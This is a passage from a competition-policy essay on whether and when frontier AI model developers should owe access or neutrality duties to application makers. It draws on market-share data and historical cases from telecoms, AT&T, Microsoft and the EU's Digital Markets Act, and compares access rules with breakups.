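### Five kinds of trigger

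| Trigger | Speed | What someone must prove | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding of abuse after litigation | Years; nearly five in the American search case | Market power and abuse of it | The duty arrives after rivals have gone |
| Interim measures | Months; almost eight over WhatsApp | A breach at first sight, and an urgent risk of irreparable harm | The order binds a firm that later wins its case |
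| Periodic market review | Can come before any refusal, but reviews may be years apart | Lasting barriers and weak competition | The regulator's forecast is wrong or out of date |
| Designation by size | Usually months after a firm qualifies | Mostly users and revenue | The rule covers large firms that control little, and misses small ones that control a lot |
| Rule for a whole sector | As soon as the law takes effect | Only that the firm sells the service | The rule burdens firms with no power to abuse |

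Abbott and Marar, in *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, prefer to wait for a finding of abuse because rules made in advance can deter useful conduct, while antitrust courts judge what a firm has done. They write mainly about training data, but the argument also applies to model access. They note that OpenAI's GPT-4 had a commanding technical lead in September 2023, and that seventeen labs had produced better models by November 2024. This is good evidence that the lead was temporary. A lawsuit over access to GPT-4 would barely have begun by then, however, and an application maker that needed the model in 2023 might not have survived for fourteen months without it.

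Interim measures need less proof. To make its WhatsApp order, the European Commission had to find that Meta appeared at first sight to have broken competition law, and that waiting risked serious and irreparable harm to competition. Harm to one company isn't enough by itself. A firm that disobeys such an order risks a fine of up to 10% of its yearly turnover, plus daily penalties. Eight months is fast for competition law but far longer than the five days' notice that Anthropic gave Windsurf. The order was only the second of its kind under a 2003 regulation, so Birch could not count on getting one.

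A regulator can also review a market before anyone complains. The EU's telecoms code, *Directive (EU) 2018/1972 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018), works this way. Its *Article 67 Market analysis procedure* lets national regulators impose duties in a market that meets three criteria:

1. Barriers to entry are high and not temporary.
2. The market's structure does not tend towards effective competition within the relevant period.
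3. Competition law alone cannot adequately deal with the problem.

The regulator then identifies firms with significant market power, which means a position equivalent to dominance, held alone or jointly with others.

Frontier models would probably meet the criterion on competition law, because the courts work slowly. Barriers to entry are also high, though people disagree about how long they last. The regulator would find it hardest to predict whether the market is becoming more competitive. It would have to consider every product that limits what Alder can charge, including open-weight models.

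The US Telecommunications Act of 1996 set a narrower test for each part of the telephone network. The FCC had to consider whether access to a proprietary element was "necessary", and whether a lack of access to other elements would "impair" an entrant's ability to offer its service. At first, the FCC counted almost any extra cost as impairment. The Supreme Court rejected this reading in *AT&T Corp. v. Iowa Utilities Board* (1999), because an entrant that earns slightly less can still provide its service. It also told the FCC to consider what entrants could get from other suppliers.

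If Birch could replace Alder's $40 model with an equally good one for $45, its profit would fall from $30 to $25 per customer, and it would probably fail the American test. Birch would have a stronger claim if no other model could handle tax clauses. But because Alder's model is proprietary, Birch would still have to show that access was necessary, which is harder than showing impairment.

Designation by size takes less analysis, and a firm can usually tell in advance whether it will qualify. But users and revenue are only a rough guide to control over an input. Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud businesses, for instance, fall below the EU's usual thresholds. In the United States, the proposed American Innovation and Choice Online Act would have the FTC and the Justice Department jointly designate large platforms. Ramzanali and Rajan think the act would probably cover AI models.

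They nevertheless prefer a neutrality law for the whole sector, and their draft has no size threshold or expiry date. Nobody would have to prove market power, so Alder would owe the duty from the first day. Birch would still have to show that Alder's discrimination was unreasonable, which could take months. A small developer's existing customers could also challenge any special deal it offered to win a new customer.

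### How concentrated is the market for models?

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of all firms' percentage shares. A market with one seller scores 10,000, and a market with ten equal sellers scores 1,000.

The most widely quoted shares come from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Tully, Redfern and colleagues (2025), in *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise*, estimated that Anthropic received 40% of companies' spending on model APIs, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Ramzanali and Rajan, who use the same data, put Meta at 8%. The index is then at least:

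40² + 27² + 21² + 8² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 + 64 = 2,834

The remaining 4% could add no more than 16 points. American merger guidelines call a market highly concentrated above 1,800.

A score of 2,834 is a good reason to examine a merger between two of these companies, but a weaker one to impose an access duty, because the index does not show which company has power or whether customers can switch. In 2023, Menlo put OpenAI at 50%, Anthropic at 12% and Google at 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. The index therefore changed little in two years, even though OpenAI lost the lead and nearly half its share.

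A threshold for individual firms would have been less stable. A duty on any developer with at least 40% of spending would have covered OpenAI in 2023, nobody in 2024 and Anthropic in 2025. OpenAI led in 2024 with 34%, according to Menlo figures that Willison (2024) quotes.

By Menlo's figures, the market has since become more concentrated. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic at 55%, OpenAI at 31% and Google at 9%, so the index is at least 4,067.

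Other sources often name a different leader. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 very large companies for the investment firm a16z, which has a stake in OpenAI. The survey left out AI coding startups, although programming is one of Anthropic's strongest areas. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, uses payment records from customers of Ramp, which sells expense-management software. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports which company's platform is the main one that businesses use to build AI agents. Langfuse (2025) counted the models its own users chose.

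| What the figure measures | Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies' API spending (Menlo Ventures) | September 2026 | 55% | 31% | 9% |
| Very large companies' spending on models (Wang and colleagues) | January 2026 | Not stated | About 56% | Not stated |
| Businesses that pay the developer anything (Kharazian) | October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | Not stated |
| Main platform for building agents (Marshall) | August 2026 | 11% | 33% | 24% |
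| Models chosen by one vendor's users (Langfuse) | September 2025 | 7.3% | 55.3% | 13.1% |

Each investor's survey ranks the company it has invested in first, but this could happen without either firm skewing its results, since they surveyed different kinds of customer at different times. It is also uncertain when Anthropic overtook OpenAI. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* (2025) already had Anthropic ahead, while Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reports that Ramp's data first showed it ahead in April 2026.

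Kharazian also finds that 1% of businesses provide 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from businesses on Ramp. A survey that misses a few of these customers could be badly wrong, and one large customer changing supplier could push a developer across a threshold. Data from short periods are even less reliable, and a law should not move a duty from one company to another because of a single day's spending on one service. On 30 November 2026, for example, customers on OpenRouter, a service that sells access to many developers' models, spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's (EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026)).

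### Which measures could a law use?

A regulator could measure **shares of API spending** by ordering developers to report their sales, rather than relying on surveys, but it would need to define the spending carefully. Ramzanali and Rajan put spending on model APIs at $37 billion in 2025, but Tully and colleagues use that figure for all generative AI and put APIs at $12.5 billion. Alder could reduce its reported share by selling model access in a package with cloud storage and attributing most of the price to the storage. It could also reduce its share to zero by refusing to sell access to anyone, which is the conduct that most needs a remedy. The measure should therefore include the access Alder supplies to its own software, valued at the API price.

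**Months of lead** over the best available alternative is closer to what matters to Birch. An independent evaluator such as Epoch AI could compare Alder's model with the best one Birch could buy or download. But Alder might lead on general tests and not on contracts, or the reverse. It could also give evaluators a weaker version while using the best one in its own software. And nobody knows how long a lead will last until somebody catches up, so if the law required a 12-month lead, the regulator could confirm it only after Alder had been ahead for a year.

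The evidence on **switching costs** is mixed. Wang and colleagues think the costs are rising, yet 81% of the companies they surveyed use or are testing three or more model families. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* calls the cost of moving between the two companies' coding models minimal. In Kharazian's data, 56.8% of businesses pay for AI, 44.8% pay Anthropic and 40.6% pay OpenAI, so at least 28.6% pay both, or about half of those that pay for any AI. But a company that pays both may still be unable to move its main product from one model to the other.

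Changes in market share do not establish how easily customers can switch either. Total spending on generative AI grew from $1.7 billion in 2023 to $37 billion in 2025, so OpenAI could have lost half its share without losing a customer. Some companies did switch, according to the Menlo report that Willison quotes, most often citing security, price and performance. A regulator could learn more by paying a few application makers to move to another model and recording the time, cost and loss of quality. It could also use records from gateways, which route companies' requests to several developers' models. Databricks runs one and already publishes each developer's share of traffic. If high switching costs earned Birch protection, it would have a reason to exaggerate them or to avoid preparing a backup. Alder could raise the real cost of switching by adding features that no other model supports.

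**Ownership of a competing application** is the easiest measure to check, mostly from company records. It has also become more important. Menlo Ventures estimates that sales of model developers' own coding agents grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while the rest of the coding market grew 2.9 times to $10 billion. This raised the developers' share from about 22% to 71%, though better products may explain much of that growth. Ownership gives Alder a motive to favour itself, but doesn't prove that it has the power to hurt Birch. It also does little to distinguish between leading developers, since nearly all of them sell applications. Alder could avoid a test that counted only full ownership by taking a minority stake or a share of revenue. The draft neutrality law prevents this by covering investments and partnerships.

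**An observed refusal** is the most direct evidence. Birch can show the regulator Alder's email and its own records of failed requests. But Alder can avoid refusing openly by raising the price to $75 or cutting Birch's usage limit until Birch's product stops working properly. A customer could also provoke a refusal by breaking its contract and then claim protection. The greatest weakness is that the evidence appears only when the harm starts. A 90-day notice rule would largely solve this, because the regulator could open a case when Alder gave notice, while Birch still had access to the model.

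### Automatic thresholds and regulators' judgment

An automatic threshold is quick, predictable and hard to lobby against once it is law, but it can also give firms a reason to limit their own growth. If the duty began at a 40% market share and Alder had 39%, Alder might turn away new customers or raise its prices to stay below the threshold, which would hurt the companies the duty is meant to help.

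A regulator using its judgment can ignore such tricks and consider whether Birch really has alternatives. Counting suppliers is often misleading. Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* (2026) argues that several telephone networks do not prove that competition is effective, and that regulators should not lift duties automatically when new networks appear. But judgment takes longer and gives large companies more chances to lobby.

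A presumption would combine some of the advantages of both. A developer that owned a competing application and had at least 30% of spending might owe a neutrality duty unless it proved within 60 days that most customers could switch cheaply. American merger policy uses its 1,800 threshold similarly, as one part of a presumption that the companies can rebut. The presumption would put the burden of proof on Alder, which has much better data about its customers than Birch does. The regulator could still impose the duty on a smaller developer after a full review.

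### Early duties and late ones

Goldstein and Salib want governments to do nothing for now, but they fairly describe the argument against waiting, which is that harm continues in the meantime and a company that has already secured a monopoly will be better able to resist regulation. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition chief, made a similar point about WhatsApp: "competition can be lost long before a final decision is adopted".

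The right trigger for a duty depends partly on what the duty costs. Suppose that a lasting bottleneck in AI models would cost application makers and their customers $200 million, and that either a notice rule or regulated prices would prevent the whole loss. The notice rule would cost developers $10 million whether or not a bottleneck appears, so it is worthwhile if the chance of one is above 5%. Regulated prices would cost $150 million in lost investment, so the chance would have to be above 75%.

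The same uncertainty about the market can therefore justify an early notice requirement but rule out early price control. Developers would lose little if the requirement later proved unnecessary, while a startup that loses access to its main model may not recover.

### Stronger duties need stronger evidence

The European Commission has proposed to write this principle into telecoms law. In January 2026 it published a draft Digital Networks Act, which Cullen International's *The DNA explained no major overhaul of SMP access rules* (2026) reports would keep the three criteria as the trigger for duties. Oxera sets out the order in which a regulator would then have to consider them:

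1. Transparency and non-discrimination.
2. Access to physical infrastructure, such as ducts and poles.
3. A standard wholesale product, the same across the EU.
4. Access to other specific parts of the network.
5. Price control and accounting rules.

The regulator would have to justify each step by showing that the earlier ones were not enough.

Lawmakers could use the same approach for AI, even though AI has no equivalent of ducts and poles. Every developer above a modest size might have to publish its terms and give notice before cutting off access. A neutrality duty could apply where the presumption applies. Regulators could set prices only after a full market review found evidence that Birch and similar companies had no good alternative and were unlikely to get one soon.

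A fixed order of remedies can also fail when the harm doesn't come from high prices. Oxera complains that the draft still concentrates on high wholesale prices and neglects loyalty discounts that stop customers from using new networks. Alder could likewise charge Birch only $25 on condition that Birch used no other model. Moving up the list to price control would not help, because the price is already low, so the regulator should be able to ban the condition directly.

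Emergency cases also don't fully fit this sequence. If Alder broke the law by giving Birch only five days' notice, a regulator should be able to act before finishing any review and order Alder to keep supplying Birch on the existing terms. The order should lapse after a few months unless the regulator finds enough evidence to continue it.

### When the duty should end

European regulators must normally review each regulated telecoms market within five years of their last decision. They must withdraw duties that the market no longer justifies. Frontier Economics notes that a coming review of the EU's list of regulated markets could remove some or all of the markets on it.

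Five years between reviews is too long for AI. Five years ago ChatGPT did not exist, and Menlo's figures show that the leading supplier changed within two years. A review every year or two would be better, even if it required simpler tests.

A review date alone may not end an outdated duty, because the duty continues if the regulator is late or reluctant to act. With an expiry date, the duty ends unless the regulator renews it. Expiry suits price control, which does the most damage if it lasts too long. However, Alder could treat Birch well until the renewal decision and cut it off afterwards. For duties that are easy to meet, such as publishing terms, a review is probably enough.

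Duties that depend on market share also need some protection against sudden changes in share. If a duty started at 40% of spending and ended only after two consecutive years below 30%, OpenAI would have come under it in 2023, on Menlo's figures. Its share then went from 34% to 27% and back to 31%, so the duty would still apply in 2026. Anthropic would have come under it in 2025. The two companies now receive 86% of API spending, so most customers would be protected whichever company led. The drawback is that OpenAI would have owed the duty in 2025 with only 27% of the market, which is easier to accept for a neutrality rule than for regulated prices.

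Customers need warning when a duty ends, just as they do when a supplier leaves. Article 67 requires regulators to give an appropriate notice period and lets them set special conditions for existing contracts. If Alder's duty lapsed in January, Birch might keep its current terms until July. Birch could use those months to test another model and find out how many of its customers would accept the replacement.

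## Whether access duties reduce concentration, and how they compare with breakups

Economists have measured what followed several earlier access duties, in telephone networks, patents and, most recently, phones, but they did not all measure the same outcome. Rivals can enter a market without taking much of it, and they can win customers without prices falling or anyone building more. A duty on Alder might therefore succeed by one of these measures and fail by the others.

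### American telephone companies after 1996

New local telephone companies gained customers quickly after the 1996 Telecommunications Act. Brookings' *Is Structural Separation of Incumbent Local Exchange Carriers Necessary for Competition?* reports that they had 8.5% of American lines at the end of 2000, and 20.9% in New York. Their national share peaked at 19.1% in June 2005 and fell to 17.1% by December 2006, according to Telecompetitor's *CLECs Losing Local Loop Market Share*. At the end of 2007, the FCC's *Local Telephone Competition* counted at least ten of them in every state except Alaska and Hawaii. The Act therefore brought many new companies into the market, but the incumbents kept more than four-fifths of the lines nationally.

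Much of the entrants' growth came from renting lines from incumbents. According to the FCC, entrants rented 17.1 million lines complete with switching in June 2004, and had 32.9 million lines in total at the end of that year. Because switching was included, an entrant could run a local telephone company with hardly any local network of its own. The FCC cut back the rental rules in 2003 and 2004, and the entrants soon stopped gaining share.

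Few entrants had built replacement local wires. Converge Digest's *Latest FCC Data 249.2 Million US Mobiles* reports that 11.7 million of the entrants' 28.7 million lines ran over their own local wires at the end of 2007. Cable accounted for 8.4 million of those, mostly on networks first built for television. The other 3.3 million, about 2% of the national total, ran over other local wires that entrants owned.

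Many entrants also failed. At least ten filed for bankruptcy in 2001, according to Institutional Investor's *A Necessary Evil*, and most of the local startups eventually did, the economist Robert Crandall reports in *Competition and Chaos* (2005). He argues that the access rules, together with the stock market bubble, led entrants to put more than $50 billion into assets that soon became worthless. That is close to the $55 billion the entrants cited to the Supreme Court in defence of low rents. Both accounts can be right, because investment figures include wasted money.

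The Cato Institute's *Who Killed Telecom?* blames the FCC for crowding too many companies into the market. That was probably one cause, but long-distance companies collapsed at the same time, so cheap access to local lines cannot be the only cause. None of these figures shows whether customers paid less.

### Less investment but faster lines in Europe

In *Regulation and Investment in Network Industries*, Grajek and Röller (2012) tracked investment by more than 70 fixed-line operators in 20 EU countries over ten years and scored each country by the number of access measures in its law. They estimate that a typical tightening of the rules reduced incumbents' stock of infrastructure by 47% in the long run. The entrants' combined stock almost doubled, but from a much smaller base. The net loss was about €16.4 billion, or nearly 23% of the industry's infrastructure.

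Grajek and Röller's result depends on how they separate cause from effect. A simple comparison of regulation and investment shows no significant relationship. They argue that this comparison misleads because regulators tend to open a network further after its owner has invested in it. The harm to investment appears only when they isolate the changes in regulation that they can trace to other causes, such as politics or the rules in neighbouring countries. Their reasoning is sound, but the finding is less secure because it depends on one statistical correction. Deutsche Telekom, an incumbent, helped to fund the work. Grajek and Röller say that they did not study prices and cannot judge whether customers were worse off.

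In *Unbundling the incumbent*, Nardotto, Valletti and Verboven (2014) measured what British customers got from unbundling, using quarterly records from BT's 5,587 local exchanges and about a million speed tests.

| Who supplied the broadband line | End of 2005 | End of 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| BT's own retail business | 26% | 24.7% |
| A rival reselling a connection that BT managed | 41% | 15.3% |
| A rival renting the line and using its own equipment | 2.2% | 37.7% |
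| The cable company | 30.8% | 22.4% |

The third row on its own overstates the success of unbundling, since BT lost hardly any retail customers. Most of the growth in that row replaced resale, and much of the rest came at the expense of cable, which had built its own network.

The clearest benefit was quality, as rivals, who spent about £100,000 on each exchange they entered, ran lines about 19% faster than BT's. BT did not speed up its own lines in response. Unbundling also led people to take up broadband sooner, but by 2009 it no longer increased the number who had it, whereas competition from cable still did. Nardotto and colleagues had no price data, so they could not calculate the overall benefit to customers.

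These two European studies are compatible, since companies can invest less in total while some customers get better service. For AI, the British result suggests that the kind of access matters a lot, because the improvement came from rivals that controlled their own equipment. Birch's access to Alder's API is more like resale, because Alder runs the model and decides how well it works. Birch would have more scope to improve the service if it could adapt the model or run the weights itself.

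### Free patents and closed markets

In 1949 the US government sued the Bell System, the group of companies that AT&T controlled, to separate its equipment maker, Western Electric, from its telephone business. After the Defense Department lobbied for Bell, the government settled in 1956 without separating them. Bell instead had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and keep out of other industries.

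*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) counted how often later inventions by other companies cited these patents. Citations rose by 17% over five years, and by 32% among startups and individual inventors. The patents included those on the transistor, and Intel co-founder Gordon Moore thought the lawsuit had helped the chip industry "to really get started".

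However, they found no increase in telecommunications equipment, the market the government had sued over. Bell's local companies still bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect anyone else's telephones. A rival that used Bell's patents to make a better telephone would therefore have had almost nobody to sell it to.

A compulsory licence can help a firm compete directly with the licensor if customers are free to choose between them. The economist Robin Mamrak found that compulsory licensing of Xerox's patents increased innovation by Japanese rivals, which began to develop smaller desktop copiers. Xerox had no control over the offices that bought copiers. By contrast, if Alder owned the word processor that most lawyers use, a cheap licence to its model might help inventors in many fields but do little for Birch.

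### Microsoft's interfaces

In June 2000 a judge ordered Microsoft to split into two companies, but an appeals court overturned the order a year later. A settlement instead required Microsoft to disclose interfaces and license the protocols that Windows used to communicate with servers. In 2004 the European Commission ordered the company to give similar information to makers of competing server software.

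Getting usable documentation from Microsoft took years. The Commission fined the company €280.5 million in 2006 for failing to supply complete information, and €899 million in 2008 for charging too much for it. A court later reduced the second fine to €860 million. The developers of Samba, a free program that lets other systems share files with Windows, obtained the documents only in December 2007.

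The remedies clearly helped products like Samba, but their effect on Microsoft's main monopoly is much harder to find. Windows still ran on roughly nine in ten desktop computers when the American settlement expired in 2011. By then Microsoft's most serious challengers were smartphones and web services, which didn't need the protocols that Microsoft had to share. Defenders of the settlement argue that it stopped Microsoft from blocking young web companies such as Google. That is plausible, but nobody can observe what Microsoft would have done without it.

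### Early results from the Digital Markets Act

The best measurements under the DMA so far concern browsers. Since March 2024, phones in the EU have had to show many users a screen for choosing a default browser. Vasquez Duque (2025), in *The Magical Number 2 (Minus Two)*, notes that authorities have often used such screens despite limited evidence that they work.

*The Effect of Choice Screens on Mobile Browser Usage* (Akesson, Amlani and colleagues, 2026) compared use of the Firefox browser in the 27 EU countries with use in 43 others. From 15 months after the choice-screen rule began, use was 113% higher on iPhones than it would otherwise have been, but only 12% higher on Android. Apple showed the screen to people who already had an iPhone, while Google mostly showed it on new devices. The effect of the same legal duty therefore depended on how each company carried it out.

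Mozilla, which makes Firefox, supplied the data and employs two of the seven researchers. The comparison with other countries is still strong. But the data cover only Firefox, so they do not show how much Chrome or Safari lost.

In July 2026 Jan Blockx, a law professor at the University of Antwerp, published an analysis of six kinds of service under the DMA. He found a real, measured gain only in browsers, according to PPC Land's *DMA gains Firefox 6 million EU users but leaves Google 90% dominant* (2026). He relied on the Firefox study for this and did not measure anything himself.

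The six million in the headline is doubtful. Akesson and colleagues counted an average of 4.8 million daily Firefox users on phones across the EU, and their overall estimate of a 26% increase implies a gain of about one million. Mozilla's *Six Million Selections Later* gives six million as the number of times people picked Firefox on a choice screen. Some of those people may have already used Firefox, and others may have stopped since.

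Results elsewhere are more limited. WhatsApp began connecting with two small messaging services, BirdyChat and Haiket, in November 2025. Akesson and colleagues also cite research that found little evidence that rival maps gained traffic after Google changed its search results. Google still dominates search, but data sharing under the new order has not begun.

Blockx expects American challengers such as Microsoft's Bing to gain most from further opening. A shift from Google to Bing would do little to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign technology, which is his subject, but it would make search less concentrated. For AI assistants, there are only forecasts. *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), a working paper from the think tank Bruegel, predicts that the Android rules could open the market to Gemini's rivals.

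### The argument that access is enough

Someone who thinks access duties make a breakup unnecessary has to believe four things:

1. Rivals will use the access.
2. Regulators can find a workable price.
3. The owner cannot secretly make the access worse.
4. Companies that use the access will eventually stop depending on the owner.

Rivals usually use access when it is good enough, as the British and American telephone companies did, but they may need to learn how. When AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952, it held symposia to teach other companies' engineers. *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger) finds that both the licences and the teaching helped the technology spread. API customers already know how to use a model, so it is fairly safe to assume that rivals would use good access to models. That assumption is less safe for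 search data, since Google's original dataset had only one licensee.

A workable price is harder to set. American rents may have attracted companies that could not survive, and Nardotto and colleagues suspect that a British price change in 2008 also encouraged too much entry. Grajek and Röller found that regulators ease access after incumbents invest, which is a particular problem for AI. Alder might accept a price of $40 today but still hesitate to build a better model if it expects the regulator to cut the price to $20 afterwards.

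The evidence suggests that secret degradation is hard to detect. Nardotto and colleagues report that nobody had submitted a claim of discrimination since BT set up Openreach in 2005. Yet in their speed tests from 2009, connections that rivals resold were about 17% slower than BT's own. Technical problems with sharing a line may explain the gap, although some people alleged that BT had slowed its rivals deliberately. If specialists cannot explain a difference in download speeds, a regulator will have even more trouble explaining why one AI product drafts leases better than another.

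A lower access price also gives Alder more reason to cheat. When the access price is $40, Alder gains $30 by winning a customer from Birch. If a regulator cuts the access price to $15 and Alder's retail price stays the same, the gain rises to $55. The regulator would therefore have to watch Alder more closely after the cut.

Enforcement can be slow even after a breach is detected. The European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026) announced a penalty in July that included €460 million for favouring Google's own services in search, a practice banned since March 2024. On the same day, CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026) complained that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved. Euronews reports that DMA investigations take twice as long as their 12-month target.

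The claim that firms given access will become independent has the weakest support. British entrants progressed from resale to using their own equipment, but they still rented BT's wires. Most American entrants with their own wires were cable companies that already had them. Grajek and Röller estimate that easier access reduced investment by individual entrants, although entrants' total investment grew.

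Blockx raises the related concern that if every app and device works fully with Android and iOS, app and device makers have less reason to support a new phone operating system. Good access to Alder's model could likewise make it harder for a new model developer to find its first customers.

Cursor is a counterexample in AI because it helped build Grok 4.5, but it did so with SpaceX, which could pay for the training. Most application makers have no such partner, so they would probably stay dependent on other firms' models, and the market for models would stay concentrated.

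### What the AT&T breakup achieved

The government sued AT&T again in 1974, and this time the case ended in a breakup. Under a settlement of January 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which became seven independent regional companies on 1 January 1984. AT&T kept Western Electric, Bell Labs and the long-distance business. The regional companies could not make equipment and had to connect every long-distance company on equal terms.

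*The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022) cites figures showing that the local companies bought 92% of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 and 58% in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. New owners with no stake in Western Electric opened this market, which free patents had not done in 1956.

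Watzinger and Schnitzer also compared patents in Bell's fields with patents in similar technologies where Bell was not active. Patents in Bell's fields rose by 19% a year, with a plausible range of 7% to 31%. Bell's own patents fell by 24%, but the number of important inventions it made did not fall, which eases the concern that a breakup would ruin a great laboratory. They found a similar increase, of about 15%, in oil technology after the breakup of Standard Oil in 1911.

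These results favour separation over decades of weaker rules, but they do not show that separation works without access duties. The regional companies owed equal access from the start, so the gains came from both remedies. The breakup also left in place the local monopolies that the 1996 Act later tried to end. Two breakups are also a small sample. In *ProMarket's When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T (2023)*, Watzinger and Schnitzer themselves warn that a breakup can have enormous costs and makes sense only if nothing cheaper would achieve the same benefits.

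### Removing the motive to discriminate

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, made the general case for separation in *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019). She argued that a company that runs a platform and also competes on it has a conflict of interest that conduct rules cannot remove. American law had often dealt with such conflicts by keeping the businesses apart. In 1906, for instance, Congress barred railroads from carrying most goods they produced themselves, so that a railroad with its own coal mine could not favour it over rival mines. The Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, has made similar arguments about AI and favours separating cloud computing from the technology giants' other businesses.

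Separation is also easier to supervise in one respect, because a regulator can check who owns a drafting business much more easily than it can check whether Alder served Birch's requests a little more slowly than its own.

Separation can raise prices for customers, though. Suppose 60,000 people would buy Alder's drafting software at $100 a month, and each extra dollar would drive away 1,000 of them. Alder's total cost is $40 per customer, so $100 is its most profitable price. If a court splits off the drafting business, which has no competitors, each company adds its own markup. The model company's most profitable price for access is $70, and the drafting company's most profitable retail price is then $130. Only 30,000 people buy at that price, and the two companies' combined profit is $2.7 million a month, compared with Alder's $3.6 million before the split.

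Economists call this double marginalisation. If many drafting companies competed, they would have to sell close to cost, and the price would return to about $100. Separation is therefore much safer when applications already compete. But even then customers pay no less than before, because the model company still has its monopoly.

Companies can also lose the benefits of working together. Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, argues that in AI partnerships, cloud companies contribute money and computing, developers contribute expertise, and most deals are not exclusive. He opposes intervention at this stage. His evidence counts against banning investment between cloud companies and developers, but it also suggests that separately owned companies can cooperate well by contract, which makes the losses from a breakup look smaller.

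Delay is a more practical objection to breakups. AT&T's breakup came more than nine years after the 1974 lawsuit, and no other monopolist has been broken up under section 2 in the last hundred years. Courts overturned the order to break up Microsoft and refused to make Google sell Chrome. A statute could require separation across a whole industry without a trial for each company, as the railroad law did, but companies would surely challenge it in court.

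### Dividing a company that makes one model

AT&T's local networks were fairly easy to divide because each served its own region. A model has no comparable parts, and half of its weights would be useless. A court could instead give two successor companies a full copy each, at almost no cost. Customers could then choose between two sellers of the same model from the first day, which no ordinary access duty can achieve.

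But the court could not copy the chips or the researchers. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips and its next model needs 80,000 of them for three months. A successor with half of Alder's chips would need almost five months, and each successor would have to pay for its own training run. Thieves would also have a second set of weights to target. Such a split would suit a model that is far ahead and likely to stay there, but would be a poor response to a six-month lead.

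Separating models from applications avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide whether a chatbot is an application or just a way of using the model. That boundary is harder to draw than the one between local and long-distance calls. Suppose the law lets Alder keep its general chatbot but makes it sell off its drafting software. If the next version of the chatbot can draft contracts as well as Birch's product, Alder will be competing with Birch again and will have the same motive to hold it back. Banning the chatbot too would take away the product that most people use.

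For these reasons, separation looks more promising lower down the supply chain. After separation, a cloud company could serve its former AI lab much as it serves other customers, and the lab would have to wait for chips like everyone else. Between models and applications, it makes sense to try neutrality rules first and keep separation as a threat if a developer repeatedly evades them. The Supreme Court used a similar threat against the St. Louis railroads in 1912.

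### Models that nobody outside can buy

An access duty normally covers something a company sells, so Alder can avoid it by using its best model only inside the company. Birch might not even know that the model exists. Alder could use the model to speed up its research, as in the earlier example of a lead that grew from 6 to 18 months. It could also sell what the model produces, such as a valuable drug, without ever offering access to the model itself.

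Separating Alder's model business from its drafting software would not change this, because the stand-alone model company could still keep its best model to itself. A stricter remedy could follow the 1956 settlement, which confined Bell to telecommunications. A similar rule could stop Alder from entering drug development or finance with a model that no competitor can use. But Watzinger and colleagues found that Bell's research shifted towards telecommunications after the settlement, so such a rule might also prevent Alder from making some discoveries.

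Lawmakers could instead require Alder to offer customers any model it has used internally for, say, six months. This would limit its private lead without interfering with early testing. But it would make Alder share a monopoly with direct rivals, and that kind of duty discourages investment the most. Some models may also be too dangerous to sell at all. And Alder could avoid the requirement by replacing each model after five months with a slightly different one.

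A duty to report is more realistic. Alder would have to tell a regulator confidentially when an internal model clearly surpassed anything it sold, and what it used the model for. Although reporting would not give Birch access to anything, it would let the regulator see a growing gap before it appeared in market shares. If Alder sold no access, the gap might never appear there.

### Economic power and political power

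Even a fair supplier can have great political influence. Alder could treat Birch and every other customer equally while it funded election campaigns, advised ministers and ran software that government departments depended on. An access duty might even increase Alder's lobbying, because a regulator's decision on price would be worth so much to it.

A breakup reduces the size of each company but doesn't necessarily keep it out of politics. AT&T's seven regional successors lobbied for years against the limits on their business, and the 1996 Act relaxed many of those limits. Mergers had reduced the seven to three by the end of 2006.

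Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that a small group could use advanced AI to seize control of a state. People who seize power have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but AI systems that do the same work might not refuse. Davidson and colleagues think the danger is greatest if one group has exclusive access to the most capable systems, so they want developers to share capabilities with several independent parties.

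This is an argument for wider access, but not mainly for the kind that Birch wants, because a company that drafts contracts can't check a coup. Courts, legislatures and independent auditors might be able to check one if they could use systems about as capable as those of the people they oversee. They would also need enough computing power, since a parliament that can afford to run 100 copies of a model has little hope of keeping up with a developer that runs a million.

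Others fear that wide access would put dangerous tools into too many hands. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang compare advanced AI to nuclear technology and want governments to keep the most dangerous capabilities and chips away from terrorists and other hostile groups. If each organisation with a certain model has a 1% chance a year of misusing it or letting someone steal it, and these risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident in a year is about 3% with three organisations and about 63% with 100.

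How much this calculation matters depends on the capability. If a model can help design a virus that kills millions, a single misuse could cause that harm, and giving more people access to it doesn't protect anyone. If it mainly helps people plan, persuade or analyse, the danger comes from having an advantage over everyone else, which wider access reduces. Lawmakers could therefore tightly restrict the first kind of capability and still open the second kind to many users. General models have both kinds, so Alder would have to block some uses without weakening the rest.

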